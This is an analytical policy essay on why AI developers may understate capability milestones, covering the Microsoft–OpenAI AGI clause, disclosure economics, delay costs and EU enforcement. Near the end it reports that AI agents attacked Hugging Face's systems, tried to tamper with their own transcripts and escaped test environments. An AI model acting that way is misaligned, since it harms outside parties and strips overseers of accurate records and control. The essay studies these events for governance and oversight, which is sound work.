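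Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at roughly 20 per cent. If OpenAI's revenue were $30 billion a year, each month before a declaration of AGI was verified would be worth about $500 million to Microsoft, though the companies had agreed to spread the payments over a longer period. Microsoft also received a stake of about 27 per cent in the restructured company, worth some $135 billion. If a verified declaration raised OpenAI's value by 10 per cent, that stake would gain $13.5 billion, more than two years of payments in this example. Microsoft still had reason to prefer a late declaration, but the new terms had made an early one much less costly.

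Under the published terms, the panel's work starts when OpenAI declares AGI. The panel could therefore reject a premature claim, but it had no stated power to act if OpenAI built AGI and did not declare it. OpenAI might have preferred not to declare AGI if, for instance, it feared new regulation or a dispute with Microsoft.

Either company could also have tried to influence the panel's answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* points out that the companies had named no members and published no criteria. Economists might concentrate on paid work and computer scientists on test results. OpenAI would presumably supply the system and much of the evidence, so it would want the strongest possible elicitation, the opposite of what a developer wants when a high score brings safety duties. Microsoft could gain by prolonging the argument. At $500 million a month, a six-month dispute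 over whether physical work counts would be worth $3 billion to it.

Under the same agreement, if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, its models would be "subject to compute thresholds" well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of 2025. The companies did not publish the figure. The threshold was presumably a limit, which would have given Microsoft a reason to report a low count of its training compute to OpenAI. Ambiguities about fine-tuning or synthetic data could then matter between the two companies as they do between a developer and a regulator. The natural reading is that the limit lapsed once OpenAI declared AGI, so in this respect Microsoft would have gained from an early declaration.

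A declaration of AGI might also have given OpenAI a new reason to leave its strongest model unreleased. The companies counted models meant only for internal use as research, and Microsoft would have lost its rights to those once the declaration was verified, while keeping its rights to released models through 2032.

On 27 February 2026, Microsoft published a joint statement with OpenAI that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. The companies still did not publish the definition. It is unclear whether the profit test still applied by then. After the restructuring, OpenAI described all its shareholders as owning the same kind of ordinary stock, so there was no longer a maximum return from which to calculate the $100 billion.

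### Amazon's $35 billion

Microsoft and OpenAI issued that statement on the day OpenAI announced a large investment from Amazon. Two days earlier, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) had relayed a report by The Information on terms still under negotiation. Under those terms, Amazon would invest $15 billion immediately and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued an initial public offering (IPO).

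The companies have confirmed only part of this. Amazon announced that the $35 billion would follow "when certain conditions are met". Amazon's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which GeekWire examined, show that Amazon could buy the remaining shares at any time until the end of 2028. It would have to buy them all if there was an IPO or a "Mandatory Funding Event", a term whose definition Amazon redacted.

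In an interview with CNBC (2026) that day, Altman said that OpenAI was not making new deals that "stop when AGI gets reached". GeekWire took this as a sign that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause. But his comment doesn't rule out the reported condition, which would have started a payment rather than stopped a partnership.

If the redacted event was an AGI milestone, an early declaration would have brought OpenAI $35 billion in cash. Amazon would have received shares in return, so it would have had reason to dispute the declaration only if it thought the shares were worth less than the agreed price or needed the money elsewhere.

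Amazon completed the investment in the summer. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports that it paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion after 30 June. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon gave no reason for the payments. A Mandatory Funding Event would have required Amazon to complete the investment within five business days. Unless the event fell in the last days of June, Amazon therefore probably made at least the first payment by choice. Nothing public shows that OpenAI told Amazon it had reached AGI.

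### The April 2026 amendment

Amazon had a more direct part in the end of Microsoft's AGI clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, again citing The Information, reports that the immediate reason for renegotiating was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon Web Services, which Microsoft thought might breach its contract with OpenAI. Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, reportedly negotiated the changes themselves.

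OpenAI (2026) did not mention AGI in its 27 April announcement. It said its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this phrase to mean that the AGI clause has ended, as does Foley's *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026). Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) more cautiously calls it an apparent reference to the clause.

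| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to an undisclosed total |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Reportedly 20 per cent of its sales of OpenAI models on Azure, its cloud service | Ended |
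| Where OpenAI can sell | Access through a programming interface on Azure only until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | Any cloud |

The announcement does not mention research methods or the panel, so an AGI condition could remain in the part of the contract that covers research methods. Neither company now gains anything under the payment or main licence terms by calling a system AGI or denying that it is.

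OpenAI could no longer stop paying Microsoft early, but its total payments were capped and it could sell anywhere. Microsoft gave up exclusivity in exchange for payments that no longer depended on a declaration of AGI. The companies dropped the clause as part of this larger bargain over cloud sales. Dropping it made sense even if neither believed AGI was close, since businesses planning data centres years ahead prefer fixed dates to a condition they can't define.

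### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI cited this promise as one of the things that aligned its incentives with a good outcome.

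This trigger in OpenAI's Charter depends on a competitor's progress, and OpenAI would lose its business if the trigger were met. OpenAI would therefore gain by understating how close the rival was or how seriously it took safety. OpenAI could also avoid the trigger by exaggerating its own progress, because the promise applies only if the rival is ahead. The Charter names no outside party to decide whether the trigger has been met, and it gives the two-year forecast only as an example of a possible condition.

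By early 2026 an outsider could have argued that the conditions were close to being met. In the CNBC interview, Altman called AGI "a near term thing" and said he thought Anthropic, despite his differences with it, really cared about safety. David Berry, an analyst whom Foley quotes, said in April that Anthropic was arguably the industry leader. But "near term" can mean more than two years, and OpenAI could reply that its own models were just as advanced. When several companies are roughly level, none clearly triggers the promise, so OpenAI's decision to keep competing is not evidence that it deliberately misjudged a rival.

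Altman's *Our principles* (2026), published the day before the April amendment, sets out five principles for OpenAI's work. He did not repeat the Charter's promise to assist a rival, though he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. In *OpenAI redefines its mission*, heise online sees a shift since 2018 towards the economic benefits of AI. Altman did not say that the principles replaced the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the promise may formally stand. If a rival pulls ahead, it could matter which document OpenAI cites.

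### What the companies said about AGI

If the clause had strongly influenced public statements, we would expect Microsoft to have played down AGI while the clause was in force and OpenAI to have talked it up. Microsoft's record fits this prediction. In February 2025, Nadella called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to claim an AGI milestone for itself. But he may have sincerely believed this, since researchers don't agree on what AGI is.

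OpenAI's statements fit this pattern less well. In January 2025, as rumours spread that OpenAI had reached AGI, Fortune (2025) quoted Altman denying that the company had built it and advising people to cut expectations "by 100x". In March OpenAI described the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems, and in August Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". A company preparing to declare AGI would hardly want its chief executive on record saying this, although he may have been trying to calm Microsoft during the talks or avoid disappointing customers. In late 2025 he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, preferred to talk about an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would define what that meant when the time came.

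Altman made his "near term" remark in February 2026, on the day the companies confirmed that the clause was unchanged, so its later removal can't explain his more confident tone. OpenAI kept the same mission after April. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) still aimed to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and named the five principles as its guide. The clearest difference is in the companies' announcements about their partnership, which devoted a paragraph to the definition of AGI in February but didn't use the word in April.

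Any later change in the companies' tone would be hard to attribute to the clause. Within about six months, OpenAI had restructured and taken investment from Amazon, while Microsoft had lost its exclusive licence and was working with Anthropic. Microsoft has less reason to promote OpenAI's models now that it sells competing ones, and OpenAI has new investors to impress.

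## What understatement does to milestones that guide safety strategy

Microsoft and OpenAI replaced their AGI trigger with fixed dates. Safety planners can't easily do the same, since they adopted milestones to avoid relying on dates. A foundation might plan to shift its budget to urgent protective work when a leading developer declares that its AI can carry out most AI research. In most months the developer would declare nothing, and the foundation would have to decide how much reassurance to take from that.

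### Silence from a reluctant developer

The answer depends on how often the developer declares a capability it has and how often it declares one by mistake. The numbers here are illustrative because nobody has measured these rates for a real company.

Suppose the foundation thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the capability already exists. In 200 such situations, it would exist in about 100. A neutral developer declares the capability in 90 of the 100 cases where it exists and in 5 of the 100 where it doesn't. It stays silent in the other 10 and 95, so its silence should lower the foundation's estimate to 10/105, or about 10 per cent. A reluctant developer declares the capability in only 30 of the cases where it exists and 1 where it doesn't. It stays silent in the other 70 and 99, so its silence should lower the estimate only to 70/169, or about 41 per cent.

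Some developers instead declare a capability whenever they can't rule it out. The table also includes one such developer, which declares the capability in 95 cases where it is real and 40 where it is not.

| Developer | Declares a real crossing | Declares a false one | Probability after silence | Probability after a declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 5% | 10% | 95% |
| Reluctant | 30% | 1% | 41% | 97% |
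| Precautionary | 95% | 40% | 8% | 70% |

In this example, reluctance makes silence weaker evidence and an admission stronger evidence. Admissions become stronger evidence only because mistaken declarations fall fivefold while true ones fall threefold. If the reluctant developer still made 2 mistaken declarations in 100, an admission would raise the probability to about 94 per cent, slightly less than an admission from the neutral developer would. The effect on silence is much larger and would be about the same in either case.

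Suppose that moving the money too late would be four times as bad for the foundation as moving it needlessly. The foundation should then move it once the probability that the milestone has been reached passes 20 per cent. When the neutral developer has declared nothing, that probability is only 10 per cent and the foundation can wait, but with the reluctant developer it is 41 per cent and the money should already have moved. Waiting for a declaration is therefore the wrong plan. The worst mistake is to take a reluctant developer for a neutral one, because the foundation would then wait in the belief that the probability was still 10 per cent.

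The public record doesn't put any company permanently in one row. When Anthropic and OpenAI applied safeguards for biological and cyber risks without proof that their models needed them, they behaved much like the precautionary developer. Holden Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's earlier policy gives a reason a developer might be reluctant, but no example of one that was. A planner therefore needs a separate estimate for each company and each kind of milestone.

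### When silence should count as an admission

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) examines the similar problem of what buyers should conclude when a seller leaves something out. In its example, a seller has boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller can't lie about the number but can refuse to give it or say something vague, such as "at least six". Buyers know the seller has counted. If the box held seven apples, the seller could have said "at least seven" and charged more, so a buyer who hears "at least six" should expect exactly six. A buyer who hears nothing should expect an empty box. Since vagueness earns the seller nothing, the seller gives the true number.

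*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can report or conceal each one. Because the salesman can always reveal everything, he never chooses a strategy that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than full disclosure would. The buyer's opinion is therefore never too low. Since a rational buyer is right on average, the opinion can't be too high in any case either, so it always matches the truth.

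A developer trying to avoid a trigger benefits from a low result. Suppose three developers score 20, 50 and 80 on a test of dangerous capability, and a regulator assumes that anyone who says nothing has the average score of 50. The developer with 20 gains by publishing. The average of the other two is then 65, so the developer with 50 publishes as well, and the regulator knows that the silent one scored 80. Grossman's point about vague statements also applies. If a company wants to look small and knows its exact figure, but says only that it used "less than 10^26 operations", a sceptical reader should assume that it used almost that many.

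AI developers publish much less than this theory predicts, partly because they face two audiences with opposite preferences. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) predicts that companies will share strong benchmark results for marketing and recruiting and may omit weak ones. An investor who finds no score will therefore suspect a weak model, while a regulator using Grossman's reasoning should suspect a dangerous one. A developer with an alarming result can stay silent and be mistaken for one with a weak result. Disclosure itself can also harm a developer, for example by revealing a trade secret, so even a developer whose results are neither weak nor alarming may prefer not to publish them.

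### Tests that outsiders don't know about

The theory has a more basic weakness in this field. Milgrom's result requires that the buyer can detect concealment, and in Grossman's example the buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information whose release would not damage the business. In one, investors don't know whether the manager has the information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and look like a manager with no news.

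A small illustrative model shows how much a developer can hide in this way. Suppose outsiders think there is a probability q that the developer has run a test of dangerous capability, and consider every score from 0 to 100 equally likely. The developer wants them to believe that its score is low, so it publishes any score below a cutoff and hides the rest. At the cutoff, publishing and silence must leave outsiders with the same estimate. The cutoff therefore equals the average score among all silent developers, including those that never ran the test, whose average is 50. Writing the cutoff as a fraction t of 100, this condition becomes

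q·t² − 2t + 1 = 0, so t = (1 − √(1 − q)) / q

| Chance that the developer has run the test (q) | Scores it hides | Share of results hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Above 59 | 41% |
| 90% | Above 76 | 24% |
| 99% | Above 91 | 9% |
| 100% | None | 0% |

Outsiders in this model know that some silent developers are hiding high scores, and they raise their estimate to allow for it. But at q = 50 per cent they raise it only from 50 to 59, so a developer with a score of 95 still looks ordinary. Even a 1 per cent chance that nobody ran the test lets the developer hide the highest scores, which matter most for a safety threshold. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, which uses a separate model, finds that a firm withholds less as investors become more likely to know whether it has received information. For AI, knowing that a company ran a particular test is therefore useful even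 when the result is secret.

People also seem to be less sceptical than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple laboratory game in which senders could reveal or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers judged the silence too generously unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average. The players weren't professional analysts, but analysts of AI get little feedback of this kind, because a developer crosses a given milestone only once and outsiders may learn the true date years later or never.

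A developer can also choose not to run a test whose results it would have to disclose. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) compares a rule that makes firms disclose what they know with one that lets them choose. For any given amount of knowledge, mandatory disclosure is better for consumers. But firms gather more information when they may keep bad results to themselves, so mandatory disclosure can lead them to test less. The paper's initial analysis covers firms that aren't liable for the harm their products cause, so it may overstate the problem for a company that expects lawsuits. In AI, a duty to publish every test of whether a model can automate research gives a developer a reason not to run one, unless another rule, such as the AI Act's duty to evaluate the largest models, requires the test.

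*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that current tests are generally not good enough to rule out a given harmful capability, so even a developer that has tested carefully may truthfully say that it doesn't know whether its model has one. A developer that stopped testing after a week because it feared the answer may truthfully say the same. Outsiders will punish the careful developer if they treat both statements as admissions, and will reward the one that stopped early if they accept both at face value.

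### Which milestones are prone to suppression

A milestone is suppression-prone if the first party to learn it has been reached is worse off when others find out. The table compares eight milestones by who learns first, who is worse off when others find out, and whether an outsider can check that the milestone has been reached.

| Milestone | Who sees it first | Who pays when it becomes known | Can an outsider check? | Prone to suppression? |
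|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute notification in Europe | Developer, often before training | Developer | The Commission can; the public can't | Yes |
| Level in a safety framework | Developer | Developer | Partly, once the model is public | Yes |
| Declaration of AGI | Developer | Depends on contracts and politics | No, without an agreed definition | Less since April 2026 |
| Internal automation figure | Developer | Developer, if a limit depends on it | No | Yes, if a limit depends on it |
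| Public benchmark | Developer, then anyone with access | Usually nobody | Yes, for released models | Little |
| Independent evaluation | Evaluator and developer | Developer | Depends on access and publication | Depends on who controls publication |
| Incident | Developer or victim | Developer, and sometimes the victim | Yes, if it affects outsiders | Mainly when it stays inside the company |
| Revenue | Developer | Usually nobody | Partly, through investors and accounts | Little |

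Internal automation is the hardest case because safety planners care about it so much. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a great deal of automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. Mandatory reporting rules either cover internal research poorly or don't specify which indicators companies must report. Some companies track indicators voluntarily, but what they publish is incomplete and uneven.

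Outsiders can track automation to a limited extent. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures of automation and its effects, and suggest that third parties could begin estimating two of them from public sources: the number of researchers, and how a company divides its computing among activities. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) treats a shift of computing and staff towards internal use as a sign of how fast automation is advancing. But such a shift could have other causes, such as having more products to test.

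Anthropic volunteered the kind of figure these proposals call for when it stated that Claude leads 26 per cent of its AI research. It may have been willing to do so because the number has few consequences. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither Anthropic nor the other company the paper discusses has proposed a value of its automation metrics at which limits would begin. If a law or policy required a pause once Claude's share reached 50 per cent, Anthropic would have a reason to define "leading" more strictly. Planners can expect better data from an indicator before anyone uses it as a trigger.

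The weak point of framework levels is often what happens after the developer concludes whether a model has reached one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one provider that aims to tell governments when a model reaches a critical capability and poses an unmitigated risk to public safety. The provider decides what information to share, and its framework does not commit it to publishing evaluation reports when it releases a model. A planner outside government could therefore miss that a model had crossed a level, even if the provider did everything it had promised.

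Public benchmarks usually overstate capability, because a high score helps sell the product. Test questions may also have leaked into the training data, which makes a model look more able than it is. Some models score too high for a test to measure further gains. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached this point on all of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. They also suggest that a study showing AI systems outperforming human researchers might alarm the public about unemployment or loss of control, in which case a developer might hold back a strong result despite its commercial value. Public benchmarks also don't cover models that developers keep to themselves.

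An independent evaluation gives the developer less control over the first assessment of a model, though the developer usually still controls access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says that evaluators who can read a model's system prompt (its standing instructions) may be able to tell whether it failed a dangerous question because it lacked the ability or because the instructions forbade an answer. Evaluators without that information could mistake a restriction for a lack of ability. Publication matters as much. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on evaluators who work inside companies, considers arrangements ranging from complete silence about a review to detailed public reports. Silence may make a company more willing to admit evaluators, but it recreates the uncertainty in Dye's model, because outsiders can't judge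 the scope or conclusions of a review they may not know took place.

Outsiders learn of an incident when it has victims outside the developer. By OpenAI's account in August 2026, Hugging Face had disclosed the July attack on its systems before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI therefore had little chance to suppress the event. If the agents had stayed on OpenAI's own network, the company would have decided whether to disclose the incident. Chan, Winter and colleagues add that the agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts, so a developer may also miss an internal incident that it would willingly have reported.

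Revenue has few of these problems because companies like to announce it, although a laboratory close to California's $500 million threshold could gain by booking a sale in January instead of December. But revenue is a poor guide to dangerous capability. A developer earns nothing directly from a model it uses only for its own research, and may earn a great deal from a harmless model that sells well.

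Planners can combine milestones reported by parties with different motives. Suppose an independent evaluator would detect the capability 70 per cent of the time when it is present and wrongly report it 5 per cent of the time when it is absent. After the reluctant developer's silence, the probability that the capability existed was 41 per cent. That falls to about 18 per cent if the evaluator also finds nothing, and rises to about 91 per cent if the evaluator finds the capability. This assumes that the two sources fail for unrelated reasons. An evaluator who tested a restricted version supplied by the developer would add much less information.

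### What delay costs

A developer may also declare a capability late, after it has grown further. The developer might spend months confirming a result or drafting a report, and some thresholds build in a delay by requiring an acceleration to last several months.

The length of task that AI systems can complete gives a rough measure of how much their capabilities grow during a delay. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent, so 89 days may be too short. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic later gave doubling times of about four months. If task length doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) during a delay of m months.

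| Delay | Growth if task length doubles every 89 days | Growth if it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 2.0 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 4.1 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 17 times | 8 times |

Suppose a developer's best model can complete eight-hour tasks when it crosses a threshold, and the developer discloses the crossing six months later. On these trends, its best model could by then complete tasks of about 23 to 33 hours. If the foundation needs another six months to hire people and award grants, the protective work would start when models can complete tasks of 64 to 137 hours. Growth compounds over the two periods, so a plan designed for the original capability may be out of date when it begins. However, danger doesn't rise in proportion to task length, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

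Delay also lengthens the time a planner has to wait before silence becomes reassuring. Suppose the reluctant developer has a 30 per cent chance of declaring a real crossing in each quarter and a 1 per cent chance of declaring a false one. If the capability had a 50 per cent chance of existing at the start of the year, the probability is 41 per cent after one silent quarter, 33 per cent after two and 20 per cent after four. A year of silence from this developer is still less reassuring than one quarter of silence from the neutral one, and task length would have grown 8-fold to 17-fold in that year. The calculation also makes silence look more reassuring than it is, because it ignores the chance of a new crossing during the year and assumes that the developer reconsiders every quarter. If the developer has decided never to declare, further silence is no evidence that the capability is absent.

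A delay in declaring that AI research has been automated would do the most harm, because that capability could shorten the doubling time itself. If progress ran at twice its current pace, a four-month doubling time would become two months, and task length would grow 8-fold during a six-month delay instead of 2.8-fold. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if recent estimates of the returns to research hold and no other bottleneck appears. At that pace, a declaration three months late would come after two and a half years of progress at today's rate. The researchers stress that the estimates rest on limited data and that shortages of computing power or the time needed for training runs could slow the process.

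## Rules and checks that make understatement harder or less profitable

Lawmakers can change what a reluctant developer gains by staying silent, while a safety planner can only give that silence less weight as evidence. In the notch model, a developer compares K, the cost of the duties above a threshold, with what it would give up by staying below. Better rules can make K smaller or harder to avoid, and outside checks make it more likely that a developer is fined for hiding a model's capabilities.

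### Smaller steps and more indicators

The simplest way to shrink a notch is to split the duties into steps. Suppose the duties above a threshold T cost 8 per cent of v, the value of a tenfold increase in compute. A developer that would otherwise choose a run between T and about 2T then stops at T, which can cut its compute by almost half. If lawmakers instead impose a quarter of the duties at each of T, 2T, 4T and 8T, each step costs 2 per cent of v and holds back only developers that would otherwise choose a run up to about 1.4 times that threshold. None gives up more than about 28 per cent of its compute.

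Phasing duties in at several compute thresholds, instead of imposing them all at one, reduces what a developer gains from a small understatement. If all duties start at a threshold T, a developer that used 1.1T and reports 0.95T escapes all of them. If they start in four equal steps from T upward, it escapes only a quarter. A developer at 9T would have to hide almost nine-tenths of its compute to escape everything. Steps don't reduce the total amount of avoidance, because more developers use less compute than they would prefer, though each cuts back by less. The overall reduction is about the same if preferred runs are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each added step also gives developers another threshold to dispute or to bunch below, as American banks did. The EU has two steps, at 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, but the demanding duties all start at the higher one.

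Lawmakers can also use several indicators. California and New York join compute and revenue with "and", whereas the Commission's power to designate models below the compute threshold works more like an "or". Suppose a law used three indicators and a developer had a 30 per cent chance of getting a false low figure accepted for each. If the law joined them with "and", the developer would need only one false figure accepted to escape, which would happen about 66 per cent of the time. If it joined them with "or", the developer would need all three accepted, which would happen about 3 per cent of the time. These percentages assume that the attempts are independent, but one set of false records might lower several figures at once.

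A rule that joins its indicators with "or" catches more harmless developers. If each indicator independently caught 5 per cent of them by mistake, three together would catch about 14 per cent. An easy way to be released from the rule, like the European rebuttal procedure but faster, would therefore matter more.

### Putting the burden on the developer

Under the AI Act, a developer has to argue its case only after its own count exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A stricter rule could require any developer above half that figure to report its total and how it was calculated. A developer at 9 × 10^24 would then have to make a statement that the regulator could check, whereas today it can stay silent. This would address underreporting directly. It would also remove the ambiguity in Dye's model, because the regulator would know that the developer had counted.

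The rule works well for compute because developers keep records of chips and training data. It works less well for dangerous capabilities because current tests often can't rule them out. A developer that has to prove a model harmless may start to act like the precautionary developer in the earlier example, so planners would learn less when it makes a declaration and more when it doesn't.

### Closing loopholes and updating thresholds

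An anti-circumvention clause lets officials disregard arrangements a company made to escape a rule. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, forbids companies to split up their services to stay below its size thresholds. The AI Act has no equally general clause for training compute. Such a clause would target definitional arbitrage, such as a developer handing the last stage of training to a friendly company so that neither passes the threshold.

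Experience with mergers suggests that these clauses help only somewhat. American rules require the antitrust agencies to disregard devices that companies use to avoid notification, yet deals still cluster just below the notification threshold, though not among the dialysis providers that Wollmann studied. Purpose is hard to prove because a company can nearly always give a commercial reason. The Commission's counting rules avoid this problem because they apply regardless of an AI provider's reasons.

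Scheduled updates address a different weakness, which is that thresholds go out of date as algorithms improve. The American merger limit changes every year, so nobody has to decide each time whether to reopen the question, but the AI Act leaves the timing to the Commission, and companies lobby over it. Suppose algorithmic progress halved the compute needed for a given ability each year. A threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger would have to fall from 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in two years, while one meant to catch only the leading models would probably have to rise. A schedule sets when the threshold changes, but lawmakers still have to choose whether to raise or lower it. A schedule can also affect when companies release models, since a company that expects a higher threshold in January has a reason to postpone a December release.

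### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that duties apply to the large companies that develop the most advanced AI instead of to individual models. A law might identify these companies by how much they spend on AI research and development. Once covered, a company couldn't avoid the duties by cutting a training run from 1.1 × 10^25 to 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, renaming a model, distilling it from a larger one or keeping it inside the company. The approach therefore counters more forms of understatement than any change to a compute threshold, and it would cover internal research, which model-based laws have difficulty covering.

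California's revenue condition goes partway, but a pure company test would have no compute condition beside it.

The main objection to thresholds based on research spending is that small companies can also build dangerous models. A small laboratory that distils a strong model cheaply could stay far below any threshold, while a large company with harmless products might have to comply. Companies can also manipulate their reported size, as French firms did when they declared 49 employees to avoid rules that applied at 50. An AI company could record some research spending as the cost of serving customers. This would matter little for the leading developers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025, so OpenAI would have had to hide almost 90 per cent of it to stay below a $1 billion threshold. The companies tempted to do this would mainly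 be those trying to catch up, and lawmakers could keep a power to designate individual models for those cases.

### The AI Office's first requests for information

None of these designs works if the regulator has to accept the developer's figures, so the AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office demand documents from providers. This power, which took effect on 2 August 2026, is most relevant to underreporting because a company can be fined simply for giving a false figure in response.

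The AI Office first used its power to request information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be right because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, published that weekend. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* quotes the post. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, also published on 26 August, counted more than 30 recipients in the United States,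 Europe and Asia.

According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety and security, and about 20 about copyright and training data. Those numbers fit the total of more than 30, so accounts that say more than 30 companies received the copyright requests alone are probably mistaken.

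The security questions concerned how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. The AI Office also sent guidance on how an outside evaluation should work. Press accounts mention no question about training compute or about why a provider considers a model below a threshold. The power could expose underreporting, but nothing public suggests that the AI Office has used it that way.

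Mätzler writes that the AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, a company that doesn't answer receives a second request and risks a fine if it still doesn't reply. Mondaq describes fines for ignoring a request but doesn't mention a second one. Either way, a company can gain some weeks by not replying, but it risks a fine if it never does.

By November the AI Office was analysing the replies. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told journalists the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on Friday 6 November. The Commission wanted to know how many times the companies' agents had escaped from test environments, which models were involved and which incidents had affected Europe. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires.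 But the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. Gaps in a company's reports are therefore not always understatement.

On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. It dated the questions about the incidents to October, so there may have been an earlier approach. Nobody had been fined, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials had sent requests and were assessing the replies.

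The case could also help settle how far the Act covers models inside a company. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts some research. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission took that view and the courts agreed, a developer would gain less by keeping a strong model unreleased.

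### Tests by the regulator

If documents aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. This addresses weak testing, because the office can use tools and fine-tuning that the developer left out. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them.

The European Commission found it harder to get access to models before it had the power to require it. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a model while Anthropic faced pressure to do the same for Claude Mythos. Anthropic had declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson said that from August the Commission would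 make sure it got access if needed.

Staff numbers are the main limit on the AI Office's testing. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the evaluation unit in July. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports over 40 people in the AI safety unit, out of more than 140 in the AI Office. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, or about two for every member of the unit Stan counted. The AI Office will have to choose a few models to test thoroughly. A developer could cite a low score from a hasty official test as evidence that its model was safe.

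*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November open letter to EU leaders from the Future Society and two other civil society groups, also signed by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The signatories warned that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asked for the EU to have more capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results.

### Independent audits and who pays for them

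Private auditors could do some of this work. Illinois is due to require independent audits from 2028, and California's plans include a registry of auditors. A registry lets the public see who is qualified and gives officials someone to hold responsible for a bad audit, but it can't by itself ensure that auditors are honest.

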